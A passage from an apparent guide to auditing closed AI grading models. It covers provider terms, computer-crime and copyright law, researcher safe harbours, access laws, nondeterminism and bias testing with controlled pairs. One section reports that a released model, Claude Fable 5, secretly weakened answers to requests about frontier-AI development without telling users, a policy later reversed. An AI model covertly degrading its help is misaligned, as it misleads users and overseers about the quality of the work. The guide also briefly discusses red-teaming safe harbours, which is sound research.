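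Several of the restrictions could apply to an audit of a grader. OpenAI prohibited the "evaluation or classification of individuals" by social behaviour or personal traits. An auditor might break that rule by asking one of its models to guess which essay writers spoke a dialect, to compare their marks. An auditor who wrote each essay with and without the dialect would have no individuals to classify. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek also prohibited impersonating people, which matters to auditors who plan to use fake users. Davidson and colleagues also concluded that the terms would prohibit research into how easily users can get past a model's safeguards.

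Some clauses may help auditors. Anthropic required customers who used its models for high-risk purposes, including academic testing, to keep a human in the process and tell the people affected. OpenAI required human review of high-stakes automated decisions in fields such as education and employment. If a school lets a closed grader set final marks without human review, an auditor can report not only any bias but also a possible breach of terms by the deployer.

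The comparison is a limited guide to risk because Davidson and colleagues studied what companies wrote, not what they enforced, and did not interview researchers who had lost access or abandoned a project. Their categories also don't separately cover reverse engineering and competing models, the clauses that matter most to an audit by query. Still, five companies' rules differed enough that a test one allows may break another's terms.

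Anthropic briefly restricted some AI research through the model itself when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model had safeguards against requests to help develop frontier language models, the most capable ones. The targets included work on pretraining pipelines and chip design, according to the model's documentation, quoted in Willison's *10th June 2026* (2026). Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the prompt or adjusting the model, without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user it won't.

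Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic changed course within 48 hours. Anthropic now visibly routes such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the revision on 11 June.

Few grading requests would have looked like requests to design a training system, so the direct effect on auditors was probably tiny. The episode matters more as a precedent, because a provider showed that it could weaken a model's answers for a chosen class of users without any sign in the reply. An auditor in that class would have measured a different grader from the one ordinary customers used. If the switch between models is visible, the auditor can record which model answered and exclude the affected verdicts. The restriction rested on an old contractual ban on developing competing models. As of November 2026, Anthropic's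 commercial use restrictions contain no separate ban on AI research.

### What a breach can cost

The most likely penalty is suspension. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes has broken its use restrictions. OpenAI tries to give notice but may suspend access without it when necessary, and Google may end access to its APIs at any time for any reason. An auditor who loses access can no longer rescore the anchor set, which can ruin a study of drift.

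Under the contracts, an auditor's financial exposure is usually modest. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months, so an auditor who had spent $750 would normally owe no more than $750. The limit doesn't apply to certain third-party claims against Anthropic, which customers agree to cover. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar twelve-month cap, but a customer who breaks the listed restrictions can be liable for indirect losses such as lost profits, and the cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct. OpenAI could argue that a researcher who knowingly broke a rule for an audit had acted wilfully.

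Legal costs could exceed any damages. Both companies send most disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and even a researcher who wins may spend months on the dispute.

### Computer-crime law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access, and lets victims sue. For years researchers feared that breaking a website's terms might count as exceeding authorized access, which would have turned a breach of contract into a federal crime.

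Christian Sandvig, who co-wrote *Auditing Algorithms*, and several other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2016. Some of them planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to look for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that breaking a public website's terms in this way would not violate the act. It then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced the prosecution they feared.

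The Supreme Court took up the same words in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money, though he was allowed to use it only for his work. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Under the majority's test, which it described as gates that are either up or down, a person who may enter a part of a computer system doesn't commit this crime by entering it for a forbidden reason.

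Under the ruling, an auditor with a valid account who sends texts through the documented interface has authorized access, even if the provider dislikes the purpose. But in a footnote, the justices declined to decide whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized or whether contracts and policies can too.

A suspended auditor who opens another account takes a much bigger risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it in a letter to stop. Facebook had also tried to block the company's IP addresses.

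An audit that doesn't violate the computer-crime act can still breach the provider's contract. The analytics company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this probably did not count as access without authorization. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and by having contractors create fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. Because hiQ's business depended on the data, an academic audit would differ in scale and in the losses a provider could show, but auditors who used fake accounts would be doing something similar to what hiQ's contractors did.

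### Two disputes over published research

Researchers at New York University built the Ad Observatory by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political adverts they saw on Facebook. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021, citing its privacy obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. An official at the agency replied in a public letter that the order did not prevent good-faith research in the public interest. No court ruled on the dispute. Facebook could cut the researchers off without having to prove anything, and the agency's letter did not restore their accounts.

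Sandvig and colleagues preferred to recruit users, partly for legal reasons. This design gave less protection than they had hoped because the researchers still depended on their own accounts, even though willing account holders made the queries.

In 2023, X Corp., the owner of the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit organisation that had published reports on hate speech on the site. X Corp. alleged that CCDH had scraped posts in breach of the site's terms and used another organisation's login to access data held by an analytics company. It sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising it had lost after the reports appeared.

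A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X's real aim was to punish CCDH for its speech. X had not claimed that the reports were false, as a defamation case would have required, and it could not use a contract claim to recover losses caused by readers' reactions to them. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, so anyone relying on the ruling needs to check the outcome. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere or permit scraping or borrowed logins. Its limit on damages is useful to auditors because a grader provider's largest loss from an audit would probably come from customers who read it and leave.

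### The copyright exemption that researchers sought

US copyright law also forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One exemption covers good-faith research into security flaws, but a grader that marks essays written in dialect too low doesn't have a security flaw in the usual sense.

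In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters of AI research asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative models. The Copyright Office recommended against it. The obstacles researchers described, such as account bans and limits on requests, came from companies' control of their own services, so an exemption from this law would not have removed them.

An auditor who sends ordinary requests to a grader through a paid interface circumvents nothing and does not need the exemption. Even if the petition had succeeded, it would not have protected that auditor's account. The current exemptions last until October 2027, and supporters can try again in the next rulemaking to show that the law itself, rather than company policy, blocks their work.

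### Safe harbours for researchers

Court rulings and copyright exemptions cannot stop a company from suspending a researcher's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who did research in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts. Companies could let independent bodies, such as universities, decide who qualified, and researchers who lost access would have a transparent way to appeal.

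One objection is that people with bad intentions would call themselves researchers to get this protection. Someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon behaves much like someone testing whether the model will give them. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would be conditional. A company could still sue or suspend anyone who broke the disclosure rules or caused harm, and the independent bodies could review applicants before they began.

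That reply is fairly convincing for audits of graders, where the potential for misuse is small. Matched refund transcripts, for example, are of little use to a criminal. The danger is greater when auditors publish the exact phrasing that gets bad work past a grader, though delaying disclosure can reduce it. Approving researchers in advance, however, would let the provider identify auditors' accounts and treat them differently, so a protected audit might need some ordinary accounts for comparison.

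Companies have adopted the idea only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give researchers free credits, but the credits don't protect a researcher's account. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a model safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Companies that sign up agree to treat such research as authorized and promise not to take legal action over it. The safe harbour applies only to those companies' own systems.

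The main contracts have changed less. The use restrictions in Anthropic's commercial terms and Google's Gemini terms still contain no general exception for good-faith research. Almost two years after the safe-harbour proposal, Davidson and colleagues were still asking for a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. Until providers agree to such an addendum, an auditor's best protection is a short written exchange with the provider before the tests begin that describes the method without revealing the inputs, though the provider will then know an audit is coming.

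### Who can demand access

With a legal right of access, auditors would not need to ask the provider's permission. Three recent laws each give some party such a right, but none gives independent researchers a general right to examine a grader sold through an interface.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving researchers a legal right to data. It applies to very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who meet its conditions, including independence from commercial interests, can apply through a national regulator for internal data to study systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content. Another provision gives qualifying researchers access to data already public on the platform. Under the detailed rules for internal data, which took effect in October 2025, researchers may request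 data about automated content moderation, among other data.

Article 40 places the duty on the platform. If a large social network uses a closed grader to remove posts, researchers can ask the network for the grader's scores and the resulting decisions, which may be better evidence than anything they could collect by querying the grader. They can't use Article 40 to demand the same from the company that sold the grader unless that company also runs a designated platform, and even then only in connection with that platform. The law doesn't cover a forum with 200,000 members or the refund company.

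Where it applies, the law can override a platform's terms. In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Digital Services Act. One breach concerned researchers' access to public data, which X's terms barred them from scraping.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its provider complies with the act or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that refuse. These powers cover the language models behind many graders, including models that customers can only query. They may not cover a narrow scoring service, because a model that only rates toxicity is hard to describe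 as general-purpose. An outside auditor can send the Commission evidence of a problem but can't compel it to open an evaluation.

The act also requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. A deployer that wants to cooperate with an audit can start by asking for this documentation.

Illinois has taken a different approach with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The law covers a company that sells a grader only if the company is also a large frontier developer, so it does not cover a small firm that sells an essay scorer. The audits concern safety at the developer, and an auditor could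 probably complete one without testing whether the company's model grades writing in two dialects alike. The law gives access to the auditor doing the required work, not to a university group that nobody has engaged.

Most outsiders therefore still have to audit a grader through an ordinary paid account. Access to the model's weights or records would let them answer questions they can't answer by querying it, but at present they can get that access only with the provider's consent or through a regulator.

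## Measuring the grader's noise before its bias

An auditor can measure the grader's noise floor with a small pilot, which will cost much less than the full audit. Without the pilot, the auditor would not know whether a difference between the verdicts on a controlled pair exceeded that floor.

### Why identical requests get different verdicts

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and at ordinary temperatures the software picks one at random, favouring high scores. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should get identical replies.

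AI graders often don't give the same verdict when run again on the same input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often verdicts changed between runs (the flip rate). Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Even at temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% on one of the 29 questions.

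Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to the way servers handle many customers at once. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because it rounds the 0.1 away, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts first. A server processes requests in batches, and its software chooses the order of additions to suit the batch size. When more people use the service, the batch grows, the order changes, and every token's score shifts slightly. The server would give the same reply if it received the same batch again, but a customer can't control who else is using the server.

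*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a tiny shift changes the reply only when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. Once one token changes, the rest of the text can diverge. Thinking Machines Lab asked an open Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies matched. In a separate speed test, that software took 42 seconds to do what the standard version did in 26, so providers have a reason not to use it.

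Many large models send each token through only a few of their internal parts, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of experts can depend on what else is in the batch, so other customers' requests can affect a reply in this way too. Small rounding differences early in a reply can also lead a reasoning model to a different chain of thought, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A grader that writes out its reasons before its verdict is therefore probably more exposed to this noise than one that replies with a single word.

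Some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, don't accept a temperature setting. A pilot on these models measures deliberate randomness and server effects together, and deployers experience the same combination.

### A study that stopped at its measuring instrument

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to find out whether a model could tell from part of a worked solution whether the final answer would be right. The grader first had to give repeatable results, judged against pass marks that they had preregistered, or fixed before collecting data. It failed in two campaigns, so they never reached their original question. The campaigns involved 52,988 request attempts, but Zhu and Zhang warn against treating that as the sample size. The two decisive results rest on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

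In the first campaign, one model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The grader, a dated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus running at temperature zero, read between a quarter and all of each solution and estimated the probability that the answer would be correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked the four solutions by probability, then repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session. The median rank correlation was 0.400, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and they had required 0.90. However, the median change in the probabilities themselves was only 0.007, within the limit of 0.03.

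In the second campaign, the grader ranked ten solutions in a single reply. At least 24 hours later, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of these requests, byte-for-byte the same. They required the same order in 99% of cases and got it in 78%. Most of the changes were small. The top choice matched in 95% of cases, and 98.6% of pairs of solutions stayed in the same order. An auditor who picked a measure after seeing these results could have called the grader unusable or almost perfectly stable. The choice of measure should depend on how the deployer uses the verdict. If only the top answer matters, the relevant figure is 95%.

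The technical records gave no warning. In both of these runs, every request got a valid reply and the recorded metadata stayed constant.

### Three causes of unstable rankings

One of the three mechanisms Zhu and Zhang identify is a bias towards particular labels. In an early version of the first campaign, the grader answered A or B, with one letter meaning "correct". When they swapped the letters' meanings, the rankings tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.632. They then asked every question both ways and averaged the results, which cancelled most of this bias.

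Near-ties were a bigger problem. About 78% of the solutions were correct, and in roughly 84% of the tasks the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. In a typical group of four, the two closest probabilities differed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Repeating a measurement usually changed a probability by 0.001 to 0.018, which was more than enough to reverse their order.

The last mechanism was variation in the replies to identical requests. Ranking solutions magnifies this variation, because even a tiny shift can swap two nearly tied solutions and change the ranking.

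The first campaign would have failed even with more sampling. Zhu and Zhang simulated a version with up to 500 yes-or-no samples per measurement, or 748,000 calls in total, and none of the 500 trials reached the 0.90 mark. About a third of the groups contained exact ties, which have no order for repeated sampling to find.

### Waiting, switching provider and self-hosting

Zhu and Zhang at first suspected that the model had changed overnight. To check, they sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. A median of 80.5% of the rankings matched exactly between two sessions on the same day, and 80.0% between sessions on different days. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%, although one day was less stable than the rest. The 78% match in the original replay was therefore about what they could have expected from two sessions on the same day.

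In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed GPT-4o snapshot the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score showed no long-term trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of its variance and moved it by up to 14% of the scale. They tested a single problem at temperature 1, and the model was answering rather than grading, so the size of the effect may not carry over to grading. The finding doesn't contradict Zhu and Zhang's result. Their same-day sessions were at least two hours apart, so a daily rhythm would have lowered both the same-day and cross-day figures.

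The size of the swings also seems to depend on the model. In the second half of August 2026, *GardenBench* (2026), a daily test of model accuracy, recorded mild changes for Claude Opus 5 but pronounced ones for two DeepSeek V4 models.

Switching providers didn't eliminate the inconsistency Zhu and Zhang found. Median same-day agreement was 87.9% for DeepSeek's model, 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 77.5% for Qwen and 74.0% for Mistral's model. System fingerprints didn't help predict agreement. DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed constant while the rankings changed. OpenAI's took 19 values in one day, and replies with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than replies with different ones.

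They also ran an open model on their own server, using software meant to keep replies from depending on the other requests in the batch. On a quiet server, 1.28% of the well-formed rankings failed to match. With eight streams of other requests running, 10.75% did, an 8.4-fold increase. Heavy load can therefore cause about as much instability as they saw on commercial services, but the test can't show that load was the cause there. Although Thinking Machines Lab had got perfect repetition from similar software, anyone relying on such software should test it under realistic load.

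From these results Zhu and Zhang derive a ladder for reporting how firmly a study can identify the model it tested:

| Level | What identifies the grader | What the auditor can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model name | How the grader behaved during the test |
| L1 | A snapshot or deployment that the provider has pinned | The weights stayed the same, but verdicts may still vary |
| L2 | The auditor's own copy, with recorded weights, software and hardware, and calculations designed not to depend on the batch | Much better repeatability on a quiet server, once the auditor has checked it |

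An outsider auditing a closed grader can reach L1 at best, because L2 requires the weights.

### Which grading tasks are steadier

Zhu and Zhang say that their tasks created a worst case. Few deployers need to rank near-identical solutions exactly, and rankings may be more stable in pipelines that compare clearly different answers.

Ordinary comparisons are steadier, but how much steadier depends on the grader. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare each pair of chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one of the test sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was about 5%. On one set, it gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of comparisons. In the rest, which were probably the close calls, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

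Totals over many items are even steadier. Gemini's rankings had the same top five chatbots in every run, although the order of some mid-ranked chatbots changed between runs of the noisier Sonnet models. All four models ran on one cloud platform, and Ayyagari did nothing to stop it from reusing stored replies. The true flip rates could therefore be higher, and reuse may partly explain Haiku's low rate.

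Graders can be very consistent when answering yes-or-no questions from a rubric. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) tested four graders on texts written for human-resources departments and found that more than 99% of verdicts agreed across repeats. The explanations varied far more. On a word-count rule, for example, a grader could return the same verdict but a different count each time, and for such rules as few as 19% of runs shared the most common explanation. Shergadwala left out conditional rules of the form "if X, do Y", which are common in refund policies, so the invented refund company can't assume that its grader would be as consistent.

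### A pilot for the refund company's grader

Zhu and Zhang recommend measuring the grader's noise first, using those measurements to simulate the planned test, and only then setting the test's pass marks. They estimate that a pilot using about 2% of their calls would have shown in advance that two of their targets were unreachable.

Suppose the refund company gives an auditor its prompt, rubric and settings. The auditor picks 50 transcripts, including many that could reasonably pass or fail, and sends each one five times within an hour. The auditor repeats this session three times that day, then once at the same hour on each of the next six days. That makes ten sessions and 2,500 requests, which would cost about $190 at the GPT-6 Astra price used earlier.

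Each request for a given transcript must be identical, and the auditor should save the full reply, the time and the model name returned. The auditor should also count a malformed reply as its own kind of result, because resending the request until a valid reply arrives would hide part of the noise. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of Gemini's replies had no readable verdict until Ayyagari made the interface enforce a fixed format. Caching should be turned off where possible, since cached replies make a grader look steadier than it is. Adding a random string to each request can also prevent caching, but it changes the prompt slightly.

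The auditor can now calculate the flip rate as Ayyagari defines it. For each transcript, this is the share of all possible pairs of runs in which the verdicts differ. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If seven runs pass and three fail, the verdicts differ in 7 × 3 = 21 of those pairs, so the flip rate is 47%. The auditor averages this rate over all the transcripts, separately for runs in the same hour, in different sessions on the same day and on different days.

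Suppose the rate is 6% within an hour and 8% between days. Both figures will overstate the noise in a normal month because the auditor chose many borderline transcripts. The auditor also learns little about any single transcript from five runs. Ayyagari calculates that a verdict that never appears in five runs could still have a probability of up to about 45%, so the averages are much more reliable than the individual rates.

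### Splitting the variance

Variance is the usual measure of how widely results spread. Splitting it by source shows the auditor whether the audit needs more transcripts, more days or more repeats. Each transcript needs several runs, because a single run can't separate random noise from differences in how the grader treats particular items. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs for this reason.

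The auditor records a fail as 1 and a pass as 0, then treats each result as an overall average plus four effects: the transcript, the day, any special effect of that day on that transcript, and the random variation between repeats. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates the variance of such effects with a standard statistical tool called a mixed model. Messing's model covers items, prompts, temperatures, graders and repeats, but an auditor can add days in the same way. With N transcripts, D days and R repeats a day, the variance of the average fail rate is:

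V(transcript)/N + V(day)/D + V(transcript and day)/(N × D) + V(repeat)/(N × D × R)

Suppose 30% of the verdicts in the pilot are fails. Using the seven sessions held at the same hour on different days, the auditor might find:

| Source | Variance of one verdict | Contribution to the variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.170 | 0.00340 |
| Day | 0.001 | 0.00014 |
| Transcript and day together | 0.009 | 0.00003 |
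| Repeat | 0.030 | 0.00002 |

These figures match the flip rates. For pass/fail verdicts, the repeat variance is half the within-hour flip rate (0.030 against 6%), and the last three variances together are half the between-day rate (0.040 against 8%). A small pilot can produce a negative variance estimate for a minor source. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which splits chatbot scores in a similar way, follows the convention of setting such estimates to zero.

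The contributions add up to about 0.0036. The square root of that is 0.06, so the average fail rate has a standard error, or typical uncertainty, of 6 percentage points. Running ten times as many repeats would barely change this, but using 200 transcripts instead of 50 would cut it to about 3 points.

Messing found a similar pattern in a safety benchmark, where the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average and random repeats accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

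Repeats help more in a paired test, because the two versions come from the same transcript and most of the variation between transcripts cancels out. The pilot's figures help determine how many pairs the bias test needs.

### Fixing the thresholds

The auditor can use the pilot's figures to simulate any rule the audit will apply. Zhu and Zhang suggest keeping a rule only if a healthy grader would pass it at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%. A rule requiring 99% of verdicts to repeat would almost always fail the refund company's grader, even if it hadn't got worse, because only 94% of its verdicts on the pilot transcripts match when repeated within an hour.

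If single verdicts are too noisy, the auditor can combine several into one measurement. Zhu and Zhang simulated this for their rankings of ten solutions. Two rankings that each combined five replies matched exactly 98% of the time, and two that each combined nine matched exactly 99.9% of the time. The auditor has to choose the number of replies in advance and keep them all, because rerunning a request until the verdict looks right biases the result.

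### Why averaging leaves bias in place

In the earlier example of 100 refund transcripts, the grader fails 12 with a plain closing summary and 5 with a bulleted one. Suppose each count typically varies randomly by about two between runs. With one run of each version, the seven-transcript gap is uncertain by about three. With ten runs of each, the uncertainty falls to about one if the runs vary independently, but the gap stays near seven because repeating the runs doesn't reduce the grader's bias.

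Reliability statistics computed from repeated runs don't reveal bias. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot on 20 responses in which the scores never changed between runs, so the statistic was a perfect 1.000 regardless of the grader's quality.

A deployer who takes a majority vote to remove noise can make the bias worse. Suppose a borderline transcript has a 60% chance of failing in its plain version and a 40% chance in its bulleted one. If the deployer grades each version 25 times and uses the majority verdict, the plain version will fail about 85% of the time and the bulleted one about 15%. The verdicts are more consistent, but the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to about 70.

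## Testing for bias with controlled pairs

Once the auditor knows how often verdicts change by chance, they can test for bias. They make a second version of each text that differs in one feature, send both versions to the grader, and count how often the verdict changes in each direction. Most of the work is making sure that nothing else differs between the two versions.

### Building the pairs

The auditor starts by writing down the feature and why it should not affect the score under this rubric. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change of tone is harmless when the criterion is accuracy but not when the criterion is tone. The feature can also lie outside the text being graded. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies graders that see a score from an earlier round. The refund company's grader would see one if the company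 sent transcripts for regrading with the first verdict attached.

A language model can write the second versions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, began with pairs of answers that people had already ranked. To test a stylistic feature, such as citations, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash add it to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. Except when testing length, they left out pairs whose worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one, so that an effect of length wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the feature being tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rejected pairs in which the rewriting seemed to have changed which answer was better, which left 291 of the 500 length pairs.

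Automatic rewriting can fail without warning. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of Turkish and English answers in which a limit on output length cut one model's false answers to a few words. The damaged set produced a statistically robust 32-point effect, and adding more pairs would only have made this false result look more certain.

People should therefore read the pairs. Chen and colleagues object that if a model decides whether an edit changes quality, the experiment tests a model against itself. They left that decision to human annotators and required at least 75% agreement. For the refund company, three people who know its rules could read both versions of a transcript, without knowing which is the original, and say whether both deserve the same verdict. The auditor drops any pair the readers can't agree on. If they keep preferring the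 bulleted summaries, bullet points may be part of what makes a summary good, and the test no longer measures bias.

The set also needs some pairs that differ in quality, because a grader that passes everything would show no bias on any feature. Chen and colleagues tested whether seven graders could detect scientific claims that went further than their evidence. When the graders were set to ignore at least 90% of harmless edits, they changed their verdicts on only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach.

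The auditor also controls for order. If the grader compares two texts, the auditor shows it each pair in both orders. If the grader scores one text at a time, the auditor sends the two versions close together and in random order, so that a change in the service during the day can't favour one version.

Finally, the auditor mixes in some identical pairs and randomly labels one copy "plain" and the other "bulleted". The gap between the labels should be close to zero. If it isn't, the fault is probably in the auditor's software. But passing this check is only weak evidence that the grader is good. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a study of 102 rows of data passed every check on identical pairs but failed both of its strict tests of usefulness.

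### The flip rate and the paired difference

In a bias test, the flip rate is the share of controlled pairs whose two versions get different verdicts. The paired difference is the share that flips one way minus the share that flips the other. For numerical scores, the paired difference is one version's score minus the other's, averaged over all pairs.

In the earlier example, the grader failed 12 of 100 transcripts with a plain closing summary and 5 with a bulleted one. Suppose 3 transcripts failed in both versions, 9 only in the plain one and 2 only in the bulleted one. The flip rate is then 11% and the paired difference is 7 percentage points.

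McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, ignores the pairs that didn't flip. If bullet points made no difference, each of the 11 flips would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would then happen about 6.5% of the time, so this result from 100 pairs narrowly misses the usual 5% standard.

A flip rate alone can make a grader look more biased than it is. Zhou and colleagues added a misleading feature and reported the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this was 10.2%, averaged over 12 features. But 384 of its verdicts changed from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points over 4,504 pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. An audit should publish the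 number of verdicts that changed in each direction.

### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a bias that makes 6% of pairs fail only in the plain version and 3% only in the bulleted one. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of reporting a bias that doesn't exist (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one if it does (the power). If s is the share of pairs that flip in either direction and d is the paired difference, the number of pairs is about:

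(1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − d²))² / d²

With s = 0.09 and d = 0.03, the answer is about 780 pairs.

Noise adds flips in both directions. In the pilot, 8% of verdicts on the same transcript differed between days, or about 4% each way. Adding this noise makes the expected split 10% against 7%. The gap is still 3 points, but s rises to 0.17 and the auditor needs about 1,480 pairs. Grading both versions of every pair would cost about $220 at the GPT-6 Astra price used earlier.

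Sending both versions within the same hour reduces the number of pairs needed to about 1,310, because the pilot found a flip rate of 6% under that condition. The size of the bias matters far more, since detecting a gap of 1.5 points would take roughly four times as many pairs as detecting a gap of 3.

### Position, length and formatting

Two studies from 2026 tested five of the same graders. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias by showing graders each pair of chatbot answers in both orders. Their score is how far the first answer's win rate is from 50%, in either direction. Soumik used controlled pairs to measure length and formatting bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a preference for longer or formatted answers.

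| Grader | Position | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | +0.44 | +0.40 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias but the strongest preference for formatting, so auditors need to test each feature separately. Newer models have not all improved. Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.083 for GPT-5.4.

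Soumik also tested for position bias, using pairs of identical answers, and found almost none in any of the five graders, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results probably disagree because a grader can call two identical answers a tie. Position matters more when the answers differ and the choice is close. The auditor should therefore use identical pairs to check the procedure, and pairs of different answers, shown in both orders, to measure position bias.

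Average bias can also be small even when many verdicts change after the two answers swap places. Across the graders in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of graders, the average preference for the first answer was only +0.14, but just 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. A grader that favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others will have a small average bias. Some of the changed verdicts will also be noise.

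The direction of a grader's order bias can depend on how the auditor asks. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of whether models give way to users, found that gpt-5-mini favoured the first option by up to 15.8 points when it restated its answer freely, but the last by up to 23.3 points in a yes-or-no format. A deployer can reduce the effect by asking in both orders and counting the result as a tie if the verdicts differ, though this doubles the cost.

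Length is harder to test because longer answers are often better. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of at most about 0.01 between length and verdict for every grader, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which strongly preferred the longer answers in Soumik's test. The designs explain much of the disagreement. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs, in which length and content vary together, so a preference for length can be hard to see. Soumik expanded answers to about 2.8 times their length without meaning to improve them. As a control, Soumik cut the endings off some answers, and all five graders preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had preferred the unpadded answers in the expansion test.

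Graders' choices can also be compared with people's. In *PRIMEAPE*, graders chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time, so people shared most of the graders' apparent preference for length.

Formatting tests can easily confound format with position. Soumik's formatted answers originally always came first, so a grader that favoured the first answer would have appeared to favour headings. Soumik then added pairs in the reverse order, and the table shows the averaged results.

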